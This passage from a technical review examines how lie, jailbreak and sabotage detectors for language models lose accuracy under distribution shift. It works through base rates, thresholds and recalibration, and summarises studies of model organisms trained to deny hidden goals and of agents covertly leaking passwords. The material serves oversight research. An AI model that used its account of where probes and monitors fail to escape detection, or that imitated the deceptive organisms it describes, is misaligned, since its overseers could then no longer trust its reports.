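| All scores, by an amount c | P(v given y) | The shape of P(v given y) | The AUROC holds, but the old threshold is wrong |

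In the last row, P(v > t + c | y) after the shift equals P(v > t | y) before it, for every t and both values of y. The row covers any shift that changes the scores this way, including one caused by a change in the model.

A change in the base rate alone, called label shift in machine learning, is the easiest to correct. The likelihood ratio stays the same, so the new posterior odds are the old posterior odds multiplied by the new prior odds and divided by the old prior odds. The earlier table of base rates shows how much such a change can move the posterior for a single detector.

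This correction assumes that only the number of lies has changed, not their kind. That assumption probably rarely holds, because whatever changes how often a model lies is also likely to change what it lies about.

### Spectrum bias in medicine

A test's sensitivity and specificity can appear to change with the patients studied, although doctors have often treated both rates as fixed. In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) asked why many tests had proved worthless after initially seeming promising. One reason was that studies had included too narrow a range of patients, both with and without the disease, which can make both rates look better than they are. They thought better studies might have prevented the early optimism about carcinoembryonic antigen, a blood marker for cancer.

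Researchers now call this spectrum bias, or the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives the example of a pregnancy test. The test would look more accurate at an antenatal clinic, where most women are either clearly pregnant or accompanying a pregnant friend, than in the wider community, where some women are in the very early stages of pregnancy.

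They also give an invented example. A family doctor wants to test patients with cold symptoms for bacterial infection, which about 10% of them have. One study compared 40 infected hospital patients with 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic and found a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each, so a positive result would mean a 78% probability of infection. A second study tested the general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which lowers that probability to 50%. The doctor used the correct base rate both times, but the first study's likelihood ratio was 32, when the correct ratio for these patients was 9.

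Real tests show similar variation. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a 2013 review in which Leeflang and colleagues examined 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests. In about a third of them, sensitivity or specificity varied with how common the disease was. Overall, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each additional percentage point of prevalence.

Adding sick people to a study can't directly change a test's specificity, because researchers measure specificity only on people without the disease. But specificity can still vary with prevalence if the disease is a matter of degree. Suppose people count as diabetic when their true blood sugar exceeds a cutoff, and the test measures blood sugar with some error. The test is mostly wrong about people near the cutoff. In a population with higher blood sugar overall, more people have diabetes, and a larger share of the healthy people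 are close to the cutoff, so specificity is lower. A larger share of the sick are also far above it, so sensitivity is higher. When Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated this, sensitivity and specificity varied by 30 percentage points and the likelihood ratios varied tenfold.

Deception may also be a matter of degree, since exaggeration shades into lying. Model organisms that researchers have trained to lie flagrantly would then resemble patients in a hospital clinic, whose disease tends to be more severe, and a probe might detect their lies more easily than an ordinary model's half-truths.

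A probe's specificity can fall when the probe moves from a test set that is half lies to a product where lies are rare, even though specificity in medicine tends to be higher where a disease is rarer. In medicine, a high prevalence often means that doctors have already selected people with suspicious symptoms, so the healthy people in the study are hard cases. Test sets for probes often pair lies with plain statements of fact, which are easy cases, like the orthopaedic patients.

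### Changes in the mix of cases

The overall false-positive rate depends on the mix of negatives, as the example of admitted failures showed. Suppose a lie detector fires on 40% of fiction and on 0.5% of other honest replies. If a share g of the honest replies are fiction, then

f = g × 0.40 + (1 − g) × 0.005

When the share of fiction among the honest replies rises from 1% to 20%, the overall false positive rate rises from 0.9% to 8.4%, even though neither the model nor the probe has changed. With a sensitivity of 95%, the likelihood ratio falls from 106 to 11. If one reply in 100 is a lie, the probability that a flagged reply is a lie falls from 52% to 10%.

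The same arithmetic applies to sensitivity, which is an average over kinds of lie, as the earlier results for Mistral Small showed.

An operator who has measured these separate rates can put a new value of g into the formula, but it is often better to use the rate for the kind of reply being judged. If the operator can see that a reply isn't fiction, they can use the 0.5% false positive rate, which gives a likelihood ratio of 190 if the detector still catches 95% of lies. For fiction, the ratio is only 2.4. The base rate must then be the share of lies among replies of that kind. With this method, the conclusion doesn't depend on how much fiction users request, but the method doesn't help if the test set lacked that kind of reply or if the fiction itself changes, for instance from fairy tales to crime stories.

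Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (*Beyond AUROC*, 2026) give a real example in which only the negatives changed. They tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They set each threshold so that 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions would exceed it. A linear probe then fired on 12% to 20% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model. The curated instructions came from a collection that had also supplied some of the probe's training examples, which may be one reason they scored lower than the real users' prompts.

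### Changes in the model

After a developer fine-tunes a model, the same text x can produce a different activation h. In Dretske's terms, fine-tuning changes a channel condition, even if users' prompts stay the same.

Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, and only the first depends on the concept. A probe trained on such activations puts all its weight on the first number. If an update swaps the two numbers, the activations carry as much information about the concept as before, but the probe now uses only the number that doesn't depend on the concept, so its firing is no longer evidence that the concept is present.

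*Renormaly* (2026), a paper on finding defects in images, proves that if a shift applies the same reversible transformation to every case, the best possible detector does as well afterwards as before, because it can undo the transformation. If the shift instead adds random noise that is independent of the case, the best possible detector cannot do better than before, because anyone with the original features could add the same noise to them. Both results concern the best detector for each situation, and a probe whose weights stay fixed can fail under either shift.

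Fine-tuning seems to change how a model encodes information more than it removes that information. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two models, updated the models, and tested the unchanged probes again. After fine-tuning, the AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the fine-tuning method. After quantization, which stores weights less precisely to save memory, it fell that much in only 1.9% of cases. New probes trained on the updated activations recovered most of the loss, so the models still encoded the concepts, but along somewhat different directions.

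Fine-tuning creates a further difficulty for lie detectors because they classify replies that the model writes. It can change those replies as well as their activations, whereas it doesn't alter the user prompts that a misuse probe classifies. It may also change what the model believes. A false statement that was a lie before fine-tuning could be a sincere mistake afterward, which would make its old label wrong.

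### When all scores move together

Suppose a probe's scores average 0 when the concept is absent and 4 when it is present, and are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A threshold of 2.33 gives a false-positive rate of 1%. The table shows how changes in these distributions affect the probe's sensitivity and specificity at this threshold.

| Change in the scores | AUROC | False-positive rate | Sensitivity | Likelihood ratio |
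|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.998 | 1.0% | 95.3% | 96 |
| All rise by 1 | 0.998 | 9.2% | 99.6% | 11 |
| All fall by 1 | 0.998 | 0.04% | 74.9% | 1,700 |
| Only those with the concept fall, by 2 | 0.921 | 1.0% | 37.1% | 37 |

If every score rises by 1, each case keeps its place in the ranking, so the AUROC can't change. But far more cases without the concept exceed the threshold, and the probe's firing is only about a ninth as strong as evidence of the concept. If every score falls by 1, firing becomes much stronger evidence of the concept, but not firing becomes weaker evidence that the concept is absent, with the negative likelihood ratio rising from 0.05 to 0.25.

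The last row is different because the two groups have moved closer together, so no threshold restores both of the original rates. Lowering the threshold to 0.33 would catch 95% of the positives again, but the probe would also fire on 37% of the negatives.

*The curious case of the test set AUROC* (2023) points out that two sets of scores can have the same AUROC but very different distributions, so a threshold that suits one may be badly wrong for the other. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found an example in a probe for harmful prompts. They kept its weights and threshold fixed and replaced the base version of Mistral 7B with the instruction-tuned version. The false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC fell by only 0.0058. The probe's sensitivity rose from 39.6% to 79.1%, but its likelihood ratio fell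 from about 39 to about 5.

The spread of the scores can change along with their average. Let μ₀ and σ₀ be the mean and standard deviation of the harmless prompts' scores before an update, and μ₁ and σ₁ the same figures afterwards. Shire and Kim replaced each old score v with

v′ = μ₁ + (v − μ₀) × σ₁ / σ₀

and counted how many of these adjusted scores exceeded the old threshold. In 90.5% of 63 tests, this reproduced the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5. Adjusting only the mean did so in 73.0%. Most of those rates had barely moved, though. Among the 22 tests with larger changes, the full adjustment worked in 17 and the mean alone in 9. Since the method uses scores from after the update, it explains the change but doesn't predict it.

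When a detector does worse on new cases, a researcher who has labels for those cases can estimate how much each cause contributed. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) did this for a fake news classifier that performed worse on unfamiliar topics. Matching the test's base rate to the original one recovered most of the loss in F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of firings that are correct. A misplaced threshold explained a substantial part of the rest.

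The audit attributes a remaining drop in average precision, from 0.9995 to 0.9475, to a real loss of ability to tell fake news from true. It assumes that this measure does not depend on the base rate or the threshold. But average precision averages the share of firings that are correct over many thresholds, and that share depends on the base rate. Part of the drop could therefore have the same cause as the loss in F1.

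### What the alarm rate can reveal

An operator usually has no labels for the cases a detector sees in use, but can count how often it fires. If the detector fires on a share q of all cases, then

q = p × s + (1 − p) × f

The first term counts correct firings and the second counts false alarms. False alarms can't exceed the total, so

f ≤ q / (1 − p)

The posterior probability is the share of firings that are correct, or p × s / q. Sensitivity can't exceed 1, so

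posterior ≤ p / q

Suppose the detector had a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% in tests, and the operator is confident that at most one reply in 1,000 is a lie. If these rates held, the detector would fire on about 1.1% of replies, but it fires on 5%. Since lies make up at most 0.1% of replies, at most 2% of the firings can be correct. The false-positive rate must therefore be between 4.9% and 5.0%, about five times the measured rate. The operator can work this out without reading any replies. An upper limit on the base rate p is enough, because both bounds get looser as p increases.

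The bound on the posterior applies to the average over all firings, so a firing with an unusually high score may be more reliable. The bound is also useless when the detector fires less often than the concept occurs, because p / q is then above 1.

The alarm rate doesn't provide a comparable check on sensitivity. If sensitivity fell from 95% to zero in this example and nothing else changed, the alarm rate would drop only from 1.09% to 1.00%, and a rise in the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.1% would be enough to hide that drop. The alarm rate can reveal missed cases only if it is below the base rate, because sensitivity can't exceed the alarm rate divided by the base rate (q / p).

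### Estimating the base rate from the alarms

Solving the same equation for p gives the formula used earlier to correct a count of firings:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Epidemiologists call this adjustment the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) gave the adjustment and showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is.

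In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues apply the estimator to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. Another study had found a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9% for a rapid test common in the region. With those rates, the estimated prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The standard error is large partly because the specificity was estimated from only 32 women without HIV, one of whom tested positive. If the false-positive rate were 5.3% instead of 3.1%, the estimated prevalence would be zero.

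The formula also assumes that s and f are the same in the new population as in the old one. Suppose 1% of replies are lies and all the scores in the earlier example rise by 1. The probe now fires on 10.1% of replies instead of 1.9%. An operator who still uses the old rates would calculate

p = (10.1% − 1.0%) / (95.3% − 1.0%) ≈ 9.6%

and conclude that the model lies almost ten times as often as it does. Putting this estimate into Bayes' theorem with the old likelihood ratio of 96 makes the error worse. The operator would be 91% confident in each firing, when only 10% of them are correct. The bound p / q doesn't catch the mistake, because the operator calculated p from q. The base rate has to come from a separate source, such as a random sample of replies that people have checked.

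A fall in the scores is easier to notice. If every score drops by 1, the probe fires on 0.8% of replies, and the estimated base rate is −0.2%. Edwards and colleagues point out that an estimate below zero or above one means the assumed rates could not have produced the observed share of positives. In a small sample, such an estimate could also arise by chance. An increase in false alarms gives no such warning, because it raises the share of positives just as an increase in lying would.

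### Recalibrating the threshold

To recalibrate a detector, a researcher chooses its threshold again in the same way as before, but on new cases without the concept.

If a distribution shift changes every score by the same amount, moving the threshold by that amount restores the original sensitivity, false-positive rate and likelihood ratio. For example, if every score rises by 1, a threshold of 2.33 becomes 3.33.

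A researcher may not need new negatives after the model changes. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through each updated model and reset the threshold using the new scores. In all nine tests where they report this repair, it brought the average false-positive rate back to within 2% of its target. The Mistral probe's sensitivity was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% after the reset. But stored prompts can't correct for a change in what users ask, because they preserve the old mix of requests. They are also less suitable for a lie detector, because the updated model would be processing honest replies that the old model generated.

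If the mix of negatives has changed, recalibration restores the false-positive rate but usually lowers sensitivity. The earlier detector, which fires on 40% of fiction, has a threshold of 2.33. If the scores for fiction, other honest replies and lies are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and lies average 4, it catches 95% of lies. When fiction makes up 20% of the honest replies, the threshold has to rise to about 3.7 to bring the false-positive rate down to 1%, and the detector then catches only 61% of lies.

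Tehabsim and colleagues saw a similar loss when they reset the thresholds on prompts from real users. The linear probe for Llama 2 went from catching 95.4% of attacks to 70.5%, averaged over twelve kinds, and it missed nearly all attacks of one kind. Its false-positive rate also fell, from 19.8% to 4.0%, so the likelihood ratio rose from about 5 to about 18, making a firing better evidence of an attack.

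Recalibrating a detector on unlabelled traffic can make it miss most positives. If the new threshold is set so that exactly 1% of the traffic exceeds it, the false-positive rate can't be much above 1%, since most of the traffic is negative. But if 5% of the traffic is positive, the detector can catch at most a fifth of the positives, because it fires on only 1% of the traffic. Shire and Kim tried a similar method, which moved the threshold after an update so that the same share of traffic exceeded it as before. When harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% of the traffic at the same time, the method made the probes less sensitive, and on one of the two datasets they caught only 20.5% to 22.9% of the harmful prompts.

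A few labelled cases can help, but how much they help depends on the measure. The probe in *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) predicts whether a model has watched enough of a video to answer a question. On new videos where "ready" cases were rarer, the probe fired far too often. Resetting its threshold on eight labelled videos closed 92.7% of the gap in accuracy between the old threshold and the best possible one. But even the best threshold was at most 2.8 percentage points more accurate than a detector that never fired, so most of the improvement came from firing less often.

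Changing a probe's threshold cannot restore a weakened signal. Shire and Kim cite experiments by Varshney in which a new threshold recovered most of the accuracy lost when scores changed uniformly, but less than half of the accuracy lost when the signal weakened.

A researcher can't detect such a loss from new negatives alone. In the last row of the table of score changes, the negatives' scores are unchanged, so a researcher who recalibrates on them will leave the threshold at 2.33. The false-positive rate is still 1%, but the sensitivity has fallen from 95% to 37%. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the likelihood ratio can be at most 100, but the researcher needs new cases in which the concept is present to find out whether it is 96 or 37.

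## Experiments on probes outside their training conditions

To find out whether a probe still detects a concept under new conditions, researchers have to test it on new cases in which the concept is present. Several groups tested probes for lying this way in 2025 and 2026, and others tested probes for cyber misuse and for cheating by AI agents. Detection ranged from almost perfect to little better than chance.

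### A published probe and its corrected threshold

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, published in February 2025 by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, presented a deception probe that later studies used as a baseline. The researchers tried two sets of training data. One contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to deceive, and the other consisted of replies to simple role-playing scenarios. They tested the probes in more realistic settings where Llama 3.3 70B behaved deceptively. They reported a sensitivity of at least 96% with the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate on the model's replies to Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions.

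The correction by Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute lowered the probe's sensitivity on role-playing scenarios to 73.2%. Since the probe detects fewer lies at the corrected threshold, that threshold must be higher than the old one, so at the old one the probe fired on more than 1% of the Alpaca replies. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the correction reduces the likelihood ratio when the probe fires only from 96 to 73. It matters much more when the probe doesn't fire, because an auditor who starts at even odds should then put the probability of a lie at 21% instead of 4%.

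The 1% false-positive rate also applies only to Alpaca replies, which Apollo Research's summary of the work, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), describes as unrelated to deception. The likelihood ratio of 73 therefore compares lies in one setting with honest replies in a different and probably easier one. If the probe fired on 5% of honest replies in role-playing scenarios, the ratio there would be about 15. Cooney's group adds that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues themselves say small changes, such as the choice of layer, could greatly change how many lies the probe caught.

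### Models told to lie and models trained to lie

In June 2026, Cooney and colleagues published a much larger test. They rebuilt the 2025 probe and added one of their own, the Did-You-Lie probe, which reads the activation where the model answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it lied in its last message. They trained it by asking models which country a famous city is in, with instructions to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. For a third detector, which used no activations, they asked the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after each reply and classified the reply by how probable each answer was. They set each detector's threshold so that it fired on 1% of Alpaca replies.

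In the first test, 31 models with between 2 billion and about a trillion parameters answered trivia questions under 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying, which gave about 5,000 replies per model. The researchers had used different prompts and questions to choose the layer and other settings. The median balanced accuracy was 0.84 for the 2025 probe and 0.82 for the new one. The detectors were generally more accurate on more capable models, with rank correlations between capability and balanced accuracy of 0.41 to 0.71, depending on the detector.

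The second test used 13 model organisms, built on two closely related models with 27 billion parameters. Between them, the organisms had seven hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or assuming that the user is a woman. To create them, the researchers described a behaviour in a prompt and collected the model's replies, then trained the model on those replies without the prompt. They then asked each organism about its hidden behaviour, which it had learned to deny, and about similar things it had no reason to hide. For example, they asked an organism that assumed the user's gender whether it knew the user's age.

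All three detectors did much worse on the organisms than on the same underlying models when those models were told to lie. The table gives medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

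The researchers retrained each detector for every organism, so outdated weights cannot explain these losses. To separate the effect of the fine-tuning from that of the behaviour, they gave the prompt about the user's gender to a model without the fine-tuning and ran the detectors on its lies. The 2025 probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.50, which is chance level, and an AUROC of 0.68, so it failed on this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC of at least 0.90, so its lower score on the fine-tuned versions seems to come from the fine-tuning, though this result covers only one behaviour in one model.

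The fourth detector was a judge, the language model GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the transcript and the organism's written reasoning. It flagged a reply if it rated its confidence that the reply was a lie at 8 or more out of 10, a threshold the researchers chose by judgement. Its balanced accuracy on the organisms was 0.82, but this is partly due to the selection described earlier, which kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief. The judge depends heavily on such reasoning. On prompted lies from Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, which don't write out their reasoning before they answer, it scored between 0.52 and 0.60, while the 2025 probe scored between 0.74 and 0.84.

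Cooney's group did not train any model against the detectors, and error rates measured on ordinary models may not hold for a model trained that way.

### How much of the loss lies in the threshold

A balanced accuracy of 0.52 means that the sensitivity exceeds the false-positive rate by only 4 percentage points. The probe's AUROC of 0.75 implies that a different threshold would do better. Let J be the largest difference between sensitivity and false-positive rate at any threshold. At a false-positive rate of f, the sensitivity is then at most f + J, and it can't exceed 1. The AUROC is the average sensitivity over all false-positive rates, so

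AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − J)² / 2

An AUROC of 0.75 requires J to be at least 0.29, so the best possible balanced accuracy, (1 + J) / 2, is at least 0.65.

If the two medians described a single organism, a better threshold would recover at least 0.13 of the 0.33 in balanced accuracy that the 2025 probe lost. If the scores were also normally distributed with the same spread for lies and honest replies, the best balanced accuracy would be 0.68, and the threshold would account for about half of the loss. The Did-You-Lie probe already had a balanced accuracy of 0.65, so under the same assumptions a better threshold would recover only about 0.03 of the 0.16 it lost.

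However, a stricter threshold than the one with the best balanced accuracy can make each firing stronger evidence of a lie. In the normal example, the threshold with the best balanced accuracy catches 68% of lies and fires on 32% of honest replies, for a likelihood ratio of about 2. A threshold with a 1% false-positive rate would catch only about 8.5% of lies, which lowers the balanced accuracy to 0.54 but raises the likelihood ratio to 8.5. The 2025 probe's balanced accuracy of 0.52 is therefore close to what we would expect from a correctly set 1% threshold on a probe that separates lies from honest replies this poorly. Lowering the threshold would improve its balanced accuracy but make each firing weaker evidence.

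The balanced accuracy alone doesn't show how strongly a firing indicated a lie in the experiment. If the 2025 probe fired on 1% of the honest replies, it fired on 5% of the lies, and its likelihood ratio was 5. If it fired on 50% of the honest replies, it fired on 54% of the lies, and its likelihood ratio was about 1.1, so a firing was almost no evidence of a lie.

### The FIBS probes on hidden goals

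The most encouraging results so far come from probes that Hollinsworth and colleagues published in October 2026 and trained on FIBS, their collection of 163,016 transcripts. All the probes read six layers of the model. The simplest kind averages one linear probe per layer and has about 31,000 parameters for a 27-billion-parameter model. Another kind, the axial probe, is a small neural network with 7.6 million parameters that combines information across the six layers and all the tokens of the last exchange.

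To score a reply, the researchers often add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and fill in the answer themselves, once with "Yes" and once with "No". They run the probe on both versions and use the difference between the two scores, which cancels out anything in the conversation that shifts both scores equally.

Their best-known result concerns two model organisms that deny having the same hidden goal. Only one is lying, and nobody could tell which from the visible text. With thresholds set in distribution, the axial probe caught 94% of the lies and fired on 3% of the honest denials, a likelihood ratio of about 31. But the 94% is for a single organism, which steers business customers towards the fictional company Bird Labs.

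The researchers tested eight organisms, seven of them built by Cooney's group. For each, they compared lies about its own goal with honest denials of goals it didn't have. They removed the written reasoning from the input and set each threshold on the organism's own honest answers, so that at most 2% of them exceeded it. The table also gives results for a simpler method, which only compares the probabilities the model assigns to "No" and "Yes" as answers to the added question.

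| Hidden behaviour | Axial probe, AUROC | Lies caught by the axial probe | Lies caught from the model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends Bird Labs to business customers | 1.00 | 94% | 89% |
| Avoids requests that would increase animal suffering | 0.94 | 50% | 35% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 48% | 74% |
| Gives Anthropic researchers overly positive feedback | 0.91 | 42% | 7% |
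| Invents citations | 0.91 | 37% | 28% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 25% | 61% |
| Promotes itself over other assistants | 0.90 | 17% | 43% |
| Gives wrong answers to maths questions in English | 0.63 | 5% | 6% |

The median sensitivity is 40%, well below the 94% for Bird Labs. With a false-positive rate of 2%, a positive result still has a likelihood ratio of about 20, but a negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.61, so it is only weak evidence against a hidden goal. The thresholds were also unusually favourable, because they came from the same honest answers that served as the test's negatives.

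Reading the activations brought little overall advantage here. The simpler method detected a median of 39% of the lies, and its median AUROC of 0.91 matched the axial probe's. The two methods often detected lies from different organisms, so an auditor might detect more lies by using both, but would also get false alarms from both.

Including an example of the hidden behaviour earlier in the conversation raised the probe's AUROC for the maths organism from 0.63 to 0.93. For the Bird Labs organism, the share of denials that the probe flagged fell to 2% when the prompt said that the user was on the free tier, where the organism behaves like an ordinary model. The unflagged denials are misses if the organism believes it has the goal in that setting, and correct negatives if it does not.

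### Thresholds carried over from the training data

An operator applying a probe to a new kind of case usually has to set the threshold on other data. Hollinsworth's group did this in two further tests, setting the thresholds so that 5% of held-out honest FIBS transcripts scored above them.

One experiment was the test described earlier, in which models denied that an answer key had changed their answers. On most of the models, the axial probe caught between 53% and 97% of the lies and fired on between 0% and 7% of the honest replies. The threshold failed on the two models with the fewest active parameters, where the axial probe and another probe that reads the whole last exchange fired on 20% to 97% of the honest replies. With the written reasoning removed, the two kinds of probe that read only the last token caught at most 42% of the lies on any model.

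In the other test, models developed in China answered 90 politically sensitive questions, on which they sometimes repeat official falsehoods. On Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more, the axial probe flagged at least 86% of the false answers and at most 4% of the honest ones. On Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, it flagged every false answer and no honest ones, while the simplest probe flagged only 17% of the false answers. At the threshold used, the axial probe also flagged most of the honest answers from the smallest Qwen model, which has 2 billion parameters.

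These are good results for thresholds that came from different conversations. However, the political test has spectrum bias, a problem familiar from medicine. A language model rated how false each answer was from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only answers rated above 90 or below 10. They discarded 81% to 92% of each model's answers, including all the evasions and half-truths rated in between. For some models, the honest answers also came from as few as two questions, so they cover little of what an operator would see.

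### Detecting sabotage by agents

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on agents that use tools. Each agent worked on an ordinary task, and in some runs a hidden instruction told it to also do something else, such as leak passwords. After each action, the researchers added a question asking whether the agent had done anything the user had not asked for, or had worked towards a hidden task. They then used the probe to score the answer "No". A language model labelled which actions served the hidden task.

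The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, a set of sabotage scenarios, and 0.980 on BashArena, in which agents administer computer systems. The strongest language-model monitors that were given the agents' actions but not their reasoning scored 0.977 and 0.976. The differences were larger at a false-positive rate of 1%. On one agent, Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the actions labelled positive than a monitor based on Kimi K3.

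A probe could not have done this well just by recognising that the agent had a secret instruction. The negative cases included everything the agent did before it first acted on that instruction, and such a probe would have wrongly fired on those actions. BashArena also provides hard negatives, since most ordinary tasks require changing a firewall's settings and some of the hidden tasks involve disabling the firewall.

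The researchers set the threshold to give a false-positive rate of 1% on the test's own negative actions, so the test doesn't show that a threshold chosen beforehand would achieve that rate. The rate is also per action, so an honest run of 30 actions would have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false positives may be a problem in real deployments.

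FIBS is largely artificial. About three quarters of its transcripts are conversations built from existing datasets with an added question such as "Did you answer accurately?" In November 2026, FAR.AI, the organisation behind FIBS, published *SynthDeception* (2026), a set of more realistic scenarios in which agents work in several fields. To examine generalisation in both directions, the follow-up trains probes on the new scenarios to detect deception and sabotage, and runs the FIBS probes on the new scenarios as the models get larger. Because the scenarios are fully synthetic, good performance on them would show that a probe can handle more varied work, but not that it can handle unscripted deception.

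### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

Cooney's group concluded that current detectors can't support confident claims about a model's beliefs, while Hollinsworth's group described its probes as highly effective. The studies can be compared on the seven organisms they share, where Hollinsworth's group reported a median AUROC of 0.94 for the axial probe and 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe.

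Part of the contrast comes from the choice of measure. At the strict thresholds in the table above, the axial probe caught a median of 37% of the lies from the seven shared organisms. With a false-positive rate of 2%, that gives a balanced accuracy of about 0.68, only slightly better than the Did-You-Lie probe's 0.65. The comparison is rough, because the 0.65 also covers organisms built on a second model and used a threshold from Alpaca replies. But it suggests that AUROC overstates how well the new probes work when false alarms must be rare.

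The input also differed. Hollinsworth's group got the 0.94 by giving the axial probe the organism's written reasoning, which states the hidden goal. A probe that merely detected a conflict between the reasoning and the answer could do well on that input. But with the reasoning removed and a question added, the median was 0.90 on the same seven organisms, so access to the reasoning can't be the main explanation.

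**Architecture.** A probe that reads several layers has a clear advantage without an added question. Single-layer linear probes trained on FIBS had median AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.86 on the shared organisms, depending on the layer. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore estimate that architecture accounts for 0.09 to 0.21, compared with a total gap of 0.19. The lower figure assumes one could have chosen the best layer in advance. Once the researchers added a question and combined six layers, the probe's complexity hardly mattered. The averaged linear probes had a median of 0.90 over all eight organisms, against 0.91 for the axial probe. Reading the whole last exchange helped in the test with the answer key, however, where the probes that read only the last token missed most lies.

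The amount of training data seems to matter more than its variety. On SHADE-Arena, the AUROC kept rising as the researchers increased the training set from 3,000 transcripts to about 153,000. When they held the number of transcripts at 15,000 or 39,000 and varied the number of conversation types, the mean AUROC changed by at most 0.015. Cooney's group had also tried training the 2025 probe on more varied data from Natarajan and colleagues. The median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81, but accuracy rose substantially on some models and fell substantially on others.

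Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, give a further reason to doubt that varied training data is enough to make a detector generalize. They trained language models to answer whether they had lied, using half of the kinds of lie in their collection, and tested them on the other half. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds in the training data but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the rest, and combining more datasets didn't help. Detectors transferred mainly between similar lies. A detector trained on models' false claims that they couldn't draw with text characters also detected models that played chess badly on purpose, but one trained on factual lies failed on role-play. These detectors were fine-tuned models, not probes, and they learned from only about 5,000 examples at a time, so larger training sets might have changed the result.

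The choice of added question had little effect on probes of large models. Changing it altered a probe's AUROC on SHADE-Arena by up to 0.33 on a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters, but by at most 0.06 on those with 9 billion or more. Cooney's group likewise found only a small difference, with a median balanced accuracy of 0.82 for "did you lie?" and 0.79 for questions about honesty or truth. Adding a question at all may matter more than which one is added. The Did-You-Lie probe detected prompted lies about gender that the 2025 probe missed, but the two also had different training data, so the question may not be the cause.

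**The target concept.** Both groups wanted to detect statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its motive, so their definitions can't account for much of the difference. The kinds of lie in the training data could still explain it. FIBS contains many transcripts in which an assistant falsely denies something about an earlier answer, and denying a hidden goal resembles this more than a false statement about a city does. Natarajan and colleagues' gains from matching the probe to the kind of deception fit this explanation. Researchers could test it by removing all the false denials about earlier answers from FIBS, keeping the number of transcripts the same, and retraining the probes.

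Together, the comparisons suggest that reading more of the activations and training on more data make a detector better at ranking lies above honest replies. They don't show that a threshold chosen in advance can catch most lies about hidden goals while rarely flagging honest replies.

### Longer prompts and a second classifier

In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues published tests of probes for cyber misuse under a different shift. The prompts became much longer, while the concept and the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, stayed the same. They trained the probes on short prompts and conversations with several turns, and set the thresholds using short validation prompts. Training on long prompts gave similar results but took more than ten times the resources.

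The error rates given earlier for two linear probes show two ways that longer prompts can damage a probe's performance. The probe that averaged its token scores missed nearly every attack in the long prompts, and its likelihood ratio was 1.7. The second probe, which took the highest running average, caught nearly every attack but raised many false alarms, so its ratio was about 7. A long text gives the second probe more chances to produce a high score, so a threshold that suits short prompts is too low for long ones. Kramár and colleagues designed new probes for this problem, including one that averages scores within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. Their designs didn't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt their prompts to the monitor.

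The same study tested a cascade that combines a probe with a language model, using two thresholds on the probe's score. The cascade treats a prompt as harmless if its score is below the lower threshold, treats it as an attack if the score is above the upper one, and sends anything in between to the language model. With about 8% of prompts going to the language model, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error were wide. One version did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost.

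An invented example shows what it means when such a system fires. Suppose the probe's scores are distributed as follows, and the language model flags 90% of the attacks and 2% of the harmless prompts it receives.

| Probe score | Attacks | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Above the upper threshold | 60% | 0.1% |
| Between the thresholds | 35% | 8% |
| Below the lower threshold | 5% | 91.9% |

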